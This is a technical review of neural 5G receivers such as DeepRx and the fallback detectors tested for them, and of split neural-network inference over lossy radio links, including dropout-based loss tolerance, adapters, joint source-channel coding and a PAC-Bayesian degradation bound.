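The output of the third step is a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each bit:

L = ln( P(bit is 1) / P(bit is 0) )

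The sign of L gives the more likely bit value, and the magnitude gives the confidence. An LLR of 0 carries no information. An LLR of ln 4, about 1.39, means that a 1 is four times as likely as a 0 (80% to 20%), and an LLR of −5 means that a 0 is more than 99% likely. Engineers call these values soft bits. The decoder needs both sign and magnitude because it uses many high-confidence bits to correct a few doubtful ones. In Elnashar's standard setting, each slot carries a block of 10,504 data bits, encoded as 16,224 bits. The block error rate is the share of blocks that still contain an error after decoding. Elnashar compares receivers by the SNR they need to reach a 10% block error rate, so a lower SNR is better.

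### What DeepRx replaces

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs designed DeepRx, a convolutional network that takes over the first three steps and leaves the decoder as it was. A public version comes from the software company MathWorks, whose MathWorks' *AI-Native Fully Convolutional Receiver* documents how it works. For each cell, the network takes in ten numbers: the real and imaginary parts of the signal at two antennas, of the known pilot grid, and of a rough channel estimate for each antenna. It puts out four LLRs per cell, one for each bit of a 16QAM symbol. Its 1.23 million parameters come from training on simulated transmissions, in which the true bits serve as labels. The loss for a bit b, which is 0 or 1, is

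ln(1 + e^L) − b·L

When L is ln 4, the loss is 0.22 if the bit is 1 and 1.61 if the bit is 0. Training therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but only under the conditions in the training data.

A conventional receiver estimates the channel from pilots alone. The network may do better by also using the data cells. A 16QAM symbol can take only 16 values, so the received data cells also contain evidence of how the channel rotated and scaled them. In *Has The Physical Layer Matured?*, an overview by engineers from several equipment and chip makers, Shafi, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that a network that performs several receiver steps jointly can exploit such links between pilots and data.

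MathWorks randomly varied the training conditions. The SNR ranged from −4 to 32 dB, the delay spread (a measure of how far apart in time the echoes arrive) from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, and the maximum Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by motion) from 0 to 500 Hz. Each slot had one or two symbols with pilots, and the modulation was always 16QAM.

### Sixteen simulated scenarios

Elnashar tested this pretrained network, without changing it, in 16 scenarios. The baseline has a delay spread of 300 nanoseconds, a Doppler shift of 5 Hz, 16QAM and two pilot symbols per slot, and each of the other 15 changes one thing. He also simulated an MMSE receiver that is given the true channel, which is impossible in practice but shows how much a better channel estimate could help. The table gives the SNR in dB at which each receiver reached 10% block error in eight of the scenarios.

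| Change from the baseline | MMSE, true channel | Conventional | DeepRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Delay spread 30 ns | 12.3 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| Delay spread 100 ns | 10.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Delay spread 1,000 ns | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Doppler shift 200 Hz | 11.6 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Doppler shift 500 Hz | 12.4 | never | 12.4 |
| QPSK instead of 16QAM | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Three pilot symbols | 6.3 | 6.4 | never |

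DeepRx needed 0.9 to 2.0 dB less signal than the conventional receiver in three scenarios: the two short delay spreads and the Doppler shift of 200 Hz (about 62 km/h at the 3.5 GHz carrier frequency). The two receivers tied in ten scenarios, eight of which are not in the table: six other channel models, a Doppler shift of 50 Hz and a layout with a single pilot symbol. In nine of the 16 scenarios, the conventional receiver was already within 0.1 dB of the one with the true channel, so a tie there is unsurprising. The equipment maker Ericsson likewise reports that well-engineered conventional algorithms often come close to the ideal, except for users at the edge of a cell or moving at high speed.

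With QPSK, DeepRx needed about 2 dB more signal than the conventional receiver. Elnashar attributes this to training in which 16QAM dominated, and MathWorks' settings contain no QPSK. The network still works with QPSK because two of the four bits in 5G's 16QAM set the signs of I and Q, just as the two bits of QPSK do. But the QPSK points lie at amplitudes that do not occur in 16QAM, which may be why the LLRs are worse. The network cannot process 64QAM because it has four outputs and 64QAM needs six LLRs per cell. The software stops with an error, so an operator would notice at once.

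DeepRx performed as well as the conventional receiver at a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, more than three times the training maximum, so operating outside the training range is not always harmful.

The differences of about 2 dB are only approximate, because Elnashar simulated only even SNR values from −2 to 18 dB, with 200 slots at each, and interpolated between them. With three pilot symbols, for example, the conventional receiver lost more than a tenth of its blocks at 6 dB and none at 8 dB, so its block error rate could have crossed 10% almost anywhere between those values. Nearly every figure in the table is 0.2 to 0.5 dB above an even number. A gain of 1.9 or 2.0 dB is therefore about the spacing between simulated values, and the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger. Elnashar estimates the standard error at about 0.3 dB, which seems optimistic. The interpolation does not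 affect the two entries marked "never", because in those cases one receiver failed across the whole range.

### Confidently wrong output

The scenario with three pilot symbols uses a layout that the 5G standard allows. The extra pilots give the receiver more information about the channel, but DeepRx had trained with only one or two pilot symbols. From 4 dB upwards it lost every block, while the conventional receiver's losses fell to zero as the signal level rose. The signal still contained the information needed to recover the data, so this is a clear case of model mismatch.

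Elnashar calls the failure silent because the network's output has the right shape, contains no invalid numbers and has LLRs of normal size. A check of the output alone would miss it. At high SNR, about 7% of the bits were wrong with an LLR larger than ln 4. A rough calculation shows that this is enough to ruin every block. The code recovers 10,504 data bits from 16,224 coded bits, a code rate of 64.7%. If 7% of the coded bits are wrong at random and the decoder has no indication of which ones, the highest workable rate is 63.4%, according to Shannon's theory. The decoder does receive a confidence for each bit, but the confidences for these wrong bits are misleading.

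The decoder's checksum shows that the blocks are lost but not why, since a bad channel would have the same effect. Elnashar considered decoding the output of both receivers and keeping whichever passed the checksum, but rejected this because one decoding run took about 9 milliseconds on his computer and a second would double that. A rule that switched to the conventional receiver after several failed blocks in a row at a good SNR would lose those blocks but need no second decoding run. The benchmark does not cover such rules because his detectors process each slot separately.

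Preventing this failure may not require a detector. The base station has to know where the pilots are to receive anything, and DeepRx takes the pilot grid as part of its input. A rule that permits the network only with the pilot layouts and modulations it was trained on would prevent both this failure and the loss with QPSK. Detectors matter more for conditions that are not signaled to the receiver, such as new kinds of echoes or a change of speed.

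### Detect-and-rollback

Elnashar's remedy runs both receivers on every slot and chooses one set of LLRs for the decoder. The simpler of his two detectors compares the signs of the LLRs and computes the share of coded bits on which the receivers disagree:

d = (number of bits with different signs) / (number of coded bits)

If d is at most 5%, the decoder gets DeepRx's output. Otherwise the system "rolls back" to the conventional output. With 16,224 coded bits, 5% is 811.2, so the system rolls back when there are 812 or more disagreements.

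The threshold works well with three pilot symbols, where DeepRx collapses. At SNRs from 8 to 18 dB, disagreement exceeded the threshold in 84% to 100% of slots, and the combined system reached 10% block error at 6.4 dB, the same as the conventional receiver alone. In the three scenarios where DeepRx was better, disagreement stayed low in enough slots for the system to keep the whole gain. However, the threshold does not detect mild deterioration. With QPSK, only 2% of slots led to a rollback, so the combined system had the same 2 dB loss as DeepRx.

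At a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, the conventional receiver is the one that fails. This shift corresponds to about 154 km/h, fast enough for a phone to travel half a wavelength during one slot, so the signal can fade and recover within it. The conventional receiver has two pilot symbols per slot and draws straight lines between them, so its channel estimate is badly wrong in between. It lost nearly every block even at 18 dB, while DeepRx matched the receiver given the true channel. The paper's conclusion lists 500 Hz among DeepRx's failures, but its results show the opposite. Shafi and colleagues report a similar pattern in simulation for another neural receiver. As the speed rose from 10 to 100 metres per second, the SNR it needed for 10% block error increased by less than 0.3 dB. The conventional receiver needed 4.1 dB at 10 metres per second and 5.9 dB at 50, and at 100 its errors stopped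 falling however strong the signal was.

The disagreement detector fails in this scenario. Averaged over all SNRs, it discarded DeepRx's good output on 60.5% of slots. At 18 dB it still did so on 18% of slots. The conventional receiver loses almost every block, so those slots alone put the block error rate near 18%, above the 10% target. Elnashar's description of the conventional receiver's bits at this speed as effectively random can't be right, because random bits would differ from correct ones half the time and cause a rollback on every slot.

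The fault lies in the measure d, which stays the same if the two receivers are swapped and so cannot indicate which of them is wrong. The rule of rolling back when d is high assumes that the conventional receiver is right. Changing the threshold doesn't help. At 1% and 5%, the system was safe with three pilot symbols but failed at 500 Hz. At 20% and 50%, it succeeded at 500 Hz but failed with three pilot symbols. At 10%, it handled neither case properly.

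### Letting the more confident receiver win

Elnashar's other detector, the confidence vote, compares the receivers' confidence only on the bits where they disagree. The two sets of LLRs have different scales, so the detector first divides each set by its own median magnitude. If DeepRx has the larger scaled magnitude on more than half of the disputed bits, the system keeps DeepRx's output. Suppose the receivers disagree on 2,000 bits and DeepRx has the larger scaled magnitude on 1,300 of them. The disagreement detector would roll back because 2,000 exceeds its threshold of 811, but the confidence vote would keep DeepRx's output.

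This rule's result can change when the receivers are swapped, whereas the disagreement count stays the same. At 500 Hz, the conventional receiver's disputed bits tend to have low confidence, so the vote favors DeepRx on most slots. The system reached 10% block error at 12.4 dB, within 0.06 dB of DeepRx alone. With three pilot symbols, however, DeepRx assigns high confidence to many of its wrong bits. These bits decide the vote on some slots, so part of the silent failure remains.

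Combining the detectors did not help either. Trusting DeepRx when either detector accepted it gave nearly the same result as the confidence vote alone, and requiring both to accept it gave nearly the same result as the disagreement count. Elnashar recommends the disagreement count for links where a silent failure is dangerous, such as industrial control, and the confidence vote for fast-moving users where capacity matters most. The first recommendation holds only while the conventional receiver works, and it might not work for a fast vehicle that sends safety messages.

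Another option is to keep using DeepRx's LLRs and train a small correction to them, with a limit on its size so that it can't do much harm. Elnashar proves that this cannot repair confident errors. With a limit of ln 4, or 1.39, the correction can turn an LLR of −1 into +0.39, which flips the bit. An LLR of −5 becomes −3.61 at best and still stands for a 0. Every wrong bit whose LLR exceeds the limit in magnitude stays wrong, so the bit error rate cannot fall below the share of such bits, about 7% with three pilot symbols. A looser limit would allow more repairs, but the correction could then also flip more of the bits that were right. Switching to the conventional receiver's output avoids the problem because it discards DeepRx's LLRs.

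### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The two detectors use only the receivers' outputs. Other researchers look for evidence in the pilots or inside the network. This is out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding at run time whether an input differs too much from the training data for the model to be trusted.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Nokia, examined the internal values of a version of DeepRx in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. Their method grouped the values that one layer produced on familiar signals into clusters and treated any signal outside the clusters as unfamiliar. All but two of the test samples with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds fell outside the clusters, whereas an older clustering method accepted 15.6% of these samples as familiar. But the new method also rejected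 21% of familiar signals, compared with about 8% for the older one. A base station that stopped using the neural receiver whenever the method rejected a signal would do so on about a fifth of ordinary slots.

SNR had the most influence on the internal values, while speed and delay spread had only a limited influence. The experiment tested only one unfamiliar condition, long delays, so it does not show whether the method would detect an unfamiliar speed.

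Such a detector doesn't depend on a working conventional receiver, but it shows only that a signal is unfamiliar, not that the bits are wrong, which is what matters when choosing between receivers. In Elnashar's benchmark, DeepRx tied with the conventional receiver at a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, so an alarm there would have been correct, but switching receivers wouldn't have helped. But in *Hybrid Neural/Traditional OFDM Receiver with Learnable Decider*, Obeed and Jian (2025), at Huawei, trained their network on one type of channel with a delay spread of 100 nanoseconds, and it did worse than the conventional receiver on another type at 1,000 nanoseconds. MathWorks' network was trained on six channel types and a wide range of delays, which may explain the difference.

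*VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) tests separately whether the inputs have changed and whether DeepRx needs retraining. A small network continuously compares the pilots with its training examples. In simulation, it detected changes in channel type, speed and delay spread with accuracies of 99%, 97% and 78%, respectively. When it detects a change, a conventional receiver runs alongside DeepRx for a while, and the system compares the bit probabilities from both. If DeepRx appears to have become the worse of the two, the system starts retraining it. Retraining started in time for 86% of the test inputs with a new channel type, 93.3% with a new speed and 94.8% with a new delay spread. The comparison still relies on the receivers' own probabilities, so confidently wrong bits could distort it as they distorted the confidence vote.

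Soltani and colleagues also showed that DeepRx handled a change from difficult training conditions to easier ones better than the reverse. When trained on signals with a strong direct path, it did worse than the conventional receiver on channels without one. When trained without a direct path, it did not fall behind on either kind of channel. A network trained at speeds of 0 to 2 metres per second did worse than the conventional receiver at 4 and above, while one trained at 18 to 20 did better even at 1. Training on long delay spreads carried over to short ones, but training on short delay spreads did not carry over to 400 nanoseconds. If these simulations are a guide, engineers should give difficult conditions priority in the training data.

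Obeed and Jian's system learns directly which receiver to choose. They ran a neural and a conventional receiver on the same simulated signals and recorded which made fewer bit errors. They then trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to predict, from the pilots alone, which would make fewer errors. Once trained, the network chooses before either receiver runs, so only one needs to run. On a random mixture of 18 channel types, the combined system matched the better receiver or beat both, because it could choose separately for each block.

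Unlike the disagreement count, this gives evidence about which receiver is wrong. Elnashar suggests a learned classifier of this general kind as a way to resolve his dilemma. However, the training data must include cases in which the neural receiver fails. Obeed and Jian added examples from a single unusual channel and found that this improved results on many other channels. Their tests kept the pilot layout fixed, so they do not show whether the small network would still work under the layout change that made DeepRx fail. It might also fail, because the pilots are its only input.

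### The cost of running both receivers

Elnashar measured how long each step takes per slot, in milliseconds, on a fast desktop processor and on an older graphics card.

| Step | Processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional receiver, before decoding | 3.69 | 13.14 |
| DeepRx, before decoding | 72.10 | 24.10 |
| Disagreement count | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Confidence vote | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Decoding | 9.12 | 8.54 |
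| Total with DeepRx alone | 81.23 | 32.64 |
| Total with disagreement detector | 85.06 | 45.95 |

Detect-and-rollback adds 4.7% to the total running time on the processor and 41% on the graphics card. The detectors themselves add little on either machine, but the conventional receiver runs slowly on the graphics card. His statement that the method adds less than 5% on both machines is therefore true only of the processor.

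A new slot arrives every millisecond, so even the faster total is more than 30 times too long for live use. These times come from research software in MATLAB, so they don't set a limit for neural receivers in general. *5G OAI Neural Receiver Testbed with USRP X410*, a page from the research radio maker Ettus Research, reports that low-complexity networks based on the DeepRx design can meet real-time limits on a graphics processor. A base station designer still has to check whether the smaller network keeps the larger one's advantage.

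The benchmark is also narrow in other ways. It uses one public model, one phone with one antenna and a base station with two, and it assumes perfect synchronization and no interference from other users. Elnashar also switched off retransmission, which real networks use to recover lost blocks.

### Training on a digital copy of a corridor

The results described so far all come from simulation. Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Reality*, warned that neural receivers trained on simulated channels may not generalize to the variety of real environments, and tested this over the air with software-defined radios. A later group exploited this dependence on environment by training a receiver for a single site before deployment, whereas Owfi and colleagues' modulation classifier adapted to a new channel after deployment.

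Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver*, began with a radar scan of a corridor with a corner. They turned the scan into a 3D model, corrected it by hand and assigned each surface a material, such as concrete, glass, wood or metal. Software then placed a simulated phone at random points in the model and traced the paths its signal would take to the base station, with up to five reflections or other interactions. This produced 28,671 channel records for training. Each training example combined one record with new random bits and noise. The network has about 435,000 parameters and, like DeepRx, passes LLRs to the standard decoder. Phones need no changes because they send ordinary 5G signals.

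The group then set up real radios in the same corridor and measured the uplink rate at five positions with three receivers. One was a conventional receiver, one was the site-trained network, and one was a neural receiver trained on the standard channel models from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks.

Only position 1 had a direct line of sight to the base station. The site-trained receiver reached 23.9 megabits per second there, compared with 15.5 for the conventional receiver and 9.5 for the generically trained one. The site-trained receiver was also fastest at positions 2 and 3, at 23.5 and 20.6, but the differences between the receivers were smaller. Its lead was largest at position 4, where it reached 16.2, compared with 4.1 for the conventional receiver and 2.4 for the generically trained one. At position 5 it reached only 3.7,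 barely above the conventional receiver's 3.4, and the generically trained one received nothing. There may have been too little usable signal at position 5 for any training to help much.

The generic network did worse than the conventional receiver at positions 1, 4 and 5, even though position 1 had a clear view of the base station. An operator who installed it because it did well in simulation would have made the service worse. This agrees with Elnashar's finding that a neural receiver is not necessarily better, and extends it to real transmissions.

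It is harder to tell how much of the site-trained receiver's lead comes from the corridor model. Chen and colleagues configured their network for one user, one antenna and one combination of modulation and code, and trained it in three stages with an additional loss for channel estimation. They compared it with the original neural receiver, so the two networks differ in more than their training channels. A fairer test would be to train the same network in the same way on each set of channels. Shafi and colleagues also urge comparison with strong conventional methods, and a better channel estimator might have narrowed the gap. Chen and colleagues report mean rates without their spread.

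The test also took place in the same corridor that supplied the training data, with simulated phones moving at walking pace or slower. It shows that a digital copy can be accurate enough to be useful, but not what happens when the owner moves a partition or parks a metal trolley at the corner. The system had no detector for such changes.

### What the standards cover

According to Shafi and colleagues, 3GPP has evaluated and standardized learned methods for tasks such as channel feedback from phone to base station, beam management (choosing the direction in which an antenna transmits) and positioning. Feedback and positioning can involve both ends of the link, so different makers have to agree on what their equipment exchanges. A neural receiver like DeepRx sits entirely inside the base station and works with existing phones, so the manufacturer can introduce one without a new signal format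 but also has to choose the monitoring method, threshold and fallback itself.

That may change with 6G. Ericsson describes strong interest in learned receivers in 3GPP's recently started 6G study. Shafi and colleagues discuss developing the network and the pilots together, with fewer pilots or none, to free more of the grid for data. In one simulation without pilots, a neural receiver using a learned set of symbols came within 0.2 dB of a strong detector that was given the true channel. However, the safeguards depend largely on pilots. Without them, a conventional receiver cannot estimate the channel in the usual way, and Soltani and colleagues' monitor and Obeed and Jian's selector have no input.

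## A neural network split across a radio link

Split inference divides a neural network across a radio link, whereas a neural receiver sits at one end of the link. A device such as a camera computes the first layers and transmits their output, a long list of numbers called features. A nearby server computes the remaining layers and produces the answer. Noise and lost packets on the link change the features, which an ordinary network always passes between layers intact.

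### Where to cut the network

A battery-powered device may lack the memory or energy to run a whole network. It could send its raw data, such as a picture, to the server instead, but transmission takes time and energy, and the original data leaves the device. Splitting the network between the device and the server is a compromise. On the smallest devices, splitting can be necessary because a model may not fit into the memory of any single one, as Jenhani, Razmi and Jukan (2026) note in *Replica-Aware Split Inference for Edge IoT Systems*.

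The best place to split the network depends on the radio channel. In *Bayes-Split-Edge*, Safaeipour, Chakareski and Hashemi (2025) used recorded traces of a mobile channel to calculate the delay for every possible split of VGG19, a standard image classifier. Early layers put out large amounts of data, and the time needed to transmit it varied by up to 45 seconds when the channel was poor. Splitting at a later layer means sending less data, but the slow device has to do more of the computing. Energy use follows the same pattern. Because the channel keeps changing, a good split can become a bad one within seconds, so they search for a split point and a transmit power in at most 20 trials.

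An early split can even produce more data than the original picture. In *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks*, Itahara, Nishio and Yamamoto (2021) split a network of five convolutional blocks that classified pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as dogs and ships. They assumed 500-byte packets and a 9-megabit-per-second link, so each packet takes 0.44 milliseconds to send. The packet counts and times below follow from these figures.

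| What the device sends | Data | Packets | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw picture, 32 × 32 pixels | 3.1 kB | 7 | 3.1 ms |
| Output of block 1 | 65.5 kB | 132 | 59 ms |
| Output of block 2 | 32.8 kB | 66 | 29 ms |
| Output of block 3 | 16.4 kB | 33 | 15 ms |
| Output of block 4 | 8.2 kB | 17 | 7.6 ms |
| Output of block 5 | 2.0 kB | 5 | 2.2 ms |

Only the last split sends less data than the picture itself. The main argument for an earlier split is privacy, since features reveal less than a picture does, but this protection is incomplete. In *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, Okada and Nishio (2026) trained a network that partly reconstructed the pictures from their features.

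### Resending lost packets or doing without them

On a digital link, each discarded packet leaves a gap in the list of features. Protocols such as TCP (Transmission Control Protocol) resend missing packets until everything has arrived. UDP (User Datagram Protocol) sends each packet once, so the gaps remain.

Resending can take a long time on a bad link. Suppose the features fill 20 packets, each transmission has an independent 50% chance of failing, and the device resends whatever is missing in rounds. The first round delivers ten packets on average and the second delivers five, but the last few can take many more attempts. The probability that all 20 have arrived after k rounds is

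(1 − 0.5^k)^20

and the average number of rounds is about 5.7. Five rounds are not enough in 47% of cases, and eight are not enough in about 8%. Each round also includes a wait while the server reports what is missing. Itahara and colleagues cite latency limits of 10 milliseconds for factory automation and 20 for smart grids, which leave little time for this.

The proposed method, SI-NR (split inference with no retransmissions), sends every packet once and computes the answer from whatever arrives, so the delay is fixed but the accuracy varies. For a split after block 1, sending once takes 59 milliseconds at any loss rate. Resending until everything has arrived takes an average of 73 milliseconds at 20% loss and 147 at 60%, not counting the waits. But even on a perfect link, 59 milliseconds exceeds both of the cited limits. Under these assumptions, only a split after block 4 or 5 leaves any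 time for computing within the 10-millisecond limit.

*EdgeSight* (2024) describes a system that receives compressed JPEG pictures, repairs damaged ones as well as it can, and passes the request to a data centre when confidence in the answer is low. At 1% packet loss, latency rose from 4.48 to 8.2 milliseconds, because 37% of requests had to go to the data centre to keep accuracy at 75%. Compression partly explains why so little loss increased latency so much, because it removes repetition in a picture that would otherwise help to fill the gaps.

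Resending data and falling back on a data centre both work only if the data still exists somewhere. But in Wi-Fi sensing, a lost packet is a missed measurement that cannot be repeated.

### Training with simulated loss

A network that always received complete features in training may do badly when some are missing. SI-NR prepares it with dropout, an older technique against overfitting. In each training step, dropout sets a random share r of a layer's outputs to zero and scales up the rest:

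x′ = x ⊙ m / (1 − r)

Here x is the list of features, m is a random list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. If r is 0.5 and the features 2, 4, 1 and 3 lose their second and fourth entries, the next layer receives 4, 0, 2 and 0. The scaling keeps the sum the same on average.

Lost packets have nearly the same effect. During use, the server fills the gaps with zeros and multiplies the remaining features by 1 / (1 − p), where p is the packet loss rate, so the next layer receives the kind of input it received in training. Because any feature may be missing in a training step, the network learns to spread the evidence over many features rather than depend on a few.

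In simulation at 20% loss, SI-NR classified about 90% of the pictures correctly, less than one point below its accuracy with complete features. When more than 60% of the features were missing, a network trained without dropout lost more than 10 points of accuracy, while one trained with 40% dropout lost only a little. The claim that SI-NR tolerates 60% loss is based on this result. With complete features, moderate dropout did not reduce accuracy, and a rate of 20% gave the highest accuracy.

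The result is less surprising given how much data the device sends. Block 1 turns the 3,072 numbers of a picture into 16,384 features, so if 60% are lost, about 6,500 remain, which is still twice as many numbers as the picture contains. The device could send the raw picture 18 times in the time this split needs. With independent losses of 60%, all seven of the picture's packets would arrive at least once in 99.9% of cases, and the server could run the whole network on an undamaged picture. An early split is therefore hard to justify for such small pictures unless the picture has to stay on the device.

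Compression reduces the excess data, but it also removes some of the redundancy that makes losses tolerable. *Communication-oriented Model Fine-tuning for Packet-loss Resilient Distributed Inference* (Itahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents a follow-up method, COMtune, that trains the network to handle both compression and packet loss. It starts with a trained network, inserts a compression step and a dropout layer at the split, and continues training. The compression either stores each feature with fewer bits or reduces the number of features. For example, storing 8 bits per feature instead of 32 would cut the 132 packets of the first split to 33.

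The COMtune paper reports higher accuracy than existing methods on CIFAR-10 over lossy links, even with compression. The method's intended use is much harder than this test, because predicting collisions from factory and roadside cameras requires a server to locate moving objects, not just classify small images.

### Adding a small network to a closed model

SI-NR and COMtune both change the weights of the network, which isn't possible when a supplier delivers it as a sealed product. Okada and Nishio designed SALT (Split-Adaptive Lightweight Tuning) for this situation. It leaves both halves of the network as they are and adds a small network S on the device. This adapter corrects the features z before transmission:

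z′ = z + S(z)

During training, a simulated channel drops features at random, the server computes the error in the final answer, and only the adapter's weights change. z′ is the same size as z, so the transmission is no longer than before. Okada and Nishio found that training at high loss rates spread the features over a larger area of each feature map, so that no small region held all the evidence.

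On CIFAR-10, the unmodified network's accuracy collapsed beyond about 50% loss, but with the adapter it stayed above 90% at 75% loss. That figure is probably for an easier task with only five of the ten classes, since the unmodified network reaches only 89.4% on all ten even with complete features. Okada and Nishio used the five-class task for most of their adaptation tests. The result therefore can't be compared directly with SI-NR's 90%.

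The unmodified network may also collapse simply because the next layer's input is too small. Okada and Nishio replace missing features with zeros but don't describe scaling up the rest. Without scaling, the next layer would receive on average a quarter of its usual total at 75% loss. Multiplying the surviving features by four, as SI-NR would, might recover some of the accuracy without an adapter.

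SALT also needs more cooperation from the supplier than "closed" suggests, because training the adapter requires the server to send back gradients, which show how each received feature affected the error. An interface that returns only answers would not be enough. The adapter also adds about 28 million multiply-and-add operations per picture, which is considerable for a small device whose part of the network takes about 55 million at the deepest split.

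In another test, on all ten classes, Okada and Nishio added Gaussian noise to the features, a common way to make pictures harder to reconstruct. Without the adapter, accuracy fell from about 89% to below 50% at a noise standard deviation of 1.1. With it, accuracy was still about 88% at 1.0 and above 84% at 1.5. This result may not carry over to noise in a radio channel. Okada and Nishio mention no limit on the size of the adapted features, so the adapter could learn to make them larger while the noise stays the same. A transmitter that sent these larger features directly as signal strengths would need more power.

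### Whether random drops represent bursts

These tests all drop features independently, whereas a radio link loses whole packets. A 500-byte packet holds 125 features of 32 bits each. If the device packed them in order, a lost packet would remove a connected piece of a feature map, which did not happen in training. SI-NR and COMtune therefore shuffle the features before packing, and the server reverses the shuffle, so a lost packet leaves 125 scattered gaps.

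Shuffling also deals with several lost packets in a row, as long as enough other packets from the same picture arrive. It can't help when a disturbance outlasts the transmission of a picture. Suppose the network is split after block 1 and the link loses 20% of its packets on average. If the losses are independent, nearly every picture loses between 10% and 30% of its features, and SI-NR is right about 90% of the time. If the losses instead come in long fades that erase every fifth picture, the server can only guess among ten classes for those pictures. Average accuracy is then about 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%, although the loss rate is the same. A fade behind an obstacle easily lasts longer than the 59 milliseconds needed to send one picture.

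Late splits are vulnerable even without bursts of loss, because their output fills so few packets. In SI-NR's tests, networks split near the output lost less accuracy at high loss rates than networks split near the input, but the simulation dropped single features rather than whole packets. The output of block 5 fits into five packets, and at 60% independent loss, all five are lost in about 8% of cases. The advantage of a late split may therefore be smaller on a real link. To test this, researchers would have to drop whole packets in patterns recorded from real radios.

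Okada and Nishio mention a related method, Loss-Adapter, which they list as requiring partial access to the network. It is a plug-in module trained with an explicit model of how packet losses are distributed, and that model could in principle include bursts of losses.

A device could also shuffle features across several pictures, so that a fade removes part of each instead of all of one. The server would then have to wait for the whole group, which brings back the delay the method was meant to avoid. For long fades, the practical safeguard is to count the packets that arrive and use a fallback when there are too few. If the packets are numbered, the server can easily detect gaps before the network computes anything.

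### Learned joint source-channel coding

A digital link encodes a picture in two separate steps. Source coding compresses it into as few bits as possible, and channel coding adds redundancy for error correction. The combination fails abruptly, as the conventional receiver did in Elnashar's simulations.

Joint source-channel coding merges compression and error correction into one step. In the learned version, a neural network turns the picture directly into the amplitudes and phases that the transmitter sends, and a second network at the receiver computes the result from the noisy values. The two networks train together with simulated noise between them. The system sends no bits or packets, so the receiver has no corrupted packets to discard, and stronger noise shifts the received values further.

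A textbook calculation shows the difference. The task is to send one random number with variance 1 in a single fixed-power transmission over a channel with Gaussian noise. The digital link uses an ideal code designed for 10 dB. The analog link sends the number itself as a signal strength, and the receiver scales the received signal to minimize the error. The table gives the average squared error, where 1 means the receiver has no information about the number.

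| SNR in use | Digital, designed for 10 dB | Analog, factor matched to the SNR | Analog, factor fixed for 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 dB | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0 dB | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

At 10 dB, both links perform equally well. Improving the channel further reduces the analog link's error but not the digital link's. At 0 dB, the digital code fails completely, but the analog receiver still recovers some information. The last column shows a learned system trained only at 10 dB. Its error rises from 0.09 at 10 dB to 0.83 at 0 dB. Lost information accounts for the increase to 0.50, and the mismatch with the training conditions accounts for the rest.

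Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Multi-Modal Edge Inference via Uncertainty-Aware Distributed Learning*, used real pictures and a simulated channel. Their baseline uses learned joint coding to identify the type of room from a colour picture and a depth image, which records how far away each point is. It was trained at an SNR of 10 dB and scored 57.0% at that level, 57.5% at 20 dB and 54.4% at 0 dB. The decline from 10 dB to 0 dB was gradual, at less than three points for ten times the noise power. The comparison includes no digital link, so it does not show at what SNR joint coding becomes the better choice.

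Joint coding has practical drawbacks too. As the COMtune paper points out, digital communication is much more widely used, and ordinary Wi-Fi and mobile equipment doesn't let applications choose the transmitted amplitudes. The receiver also loses its checksum, so failures can go undetected. On a digital link, the server can detect missing packets, but with joint coding it always receives a complete set of features, even if they are mostly noise.

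### The channel as a random layer

A network trained with a simulated channel may do worse on the real one. In *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Channel-Induced Degradation in Edge Inference*, He, Yu and Zhu (2026) derive a mathematical limit on how much worse it can do. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the difference between a model's error in training and its error in use. It treats the result of training as a probability distribution over weights rather than one fixed set.

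They describe the channel as an extra layer of the network:

f_received = M · f_sent + B

The matrix M stands for fading and the vector B for noise. In an ordinary layer, training sets such weights and they then stay fixed. In the channel layer, chance sets them anew for each transmission. The designer chooses a distribution for the artificial channel used in training, and the surroundings determine the distribution in use. The quantity of interest, Δ, is the expected loss in use minus the average loss on the training examples. The paper's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

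Δ ≤ √( 2σ₀² · (I + D_channel) ) + √( 2σ² · (D_weights + ln(√n / ε)) / (n − 1) )

The terms have the following meanings:

- D_channel is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the artificial channel and the real one. It is zero if their statistics match.
- I is the mutual information between the trained weights and the particular channel values drawn in training. It is large if the network has adapted to those values, which will not recur, and so measures a kind of overfitting.
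- D_weights measures how far training moved the weights from a distribution fixed before the data were known.
- n is the number of training examples. The second root shrinks as n grows, as in bounds for networks without a channel.
- σ₀ and σ describe how widely the loss can vary. For a loss between 0 and 1, both can be set to one half.

The first root is the penalty due to the channel, and more training examples do not directly reduce it. The quantity I can remain above zero even when the statistics match perfectly.

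#### A numerical check of the bound

The following example is not from the paper. Each feature has a power of 1, and the channel adds Gaussian noise without fading. Training takes place at 10 dB, where the noise variance is 0.1, and use at 0 dB, where it is 1. The divergence per feature is

D = ½ · (0.1 − 1 − ln 0.1) = 0.70 nats

The noise in each feature is independent, so the divergences of the 64 features add up to 44.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). With σ₀ = 0.5 and I set to zero to favour the bound, the channel term is √(0.5 × 44.9), or about 4.7. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than 1, so the bound does not constrain this system's loss. Three features are enough to push the channel term above 1. With 64 features, it exceeds 1 if the SNR in use is about 1.6 dB lower than in training, which is a small error for a radio designer.

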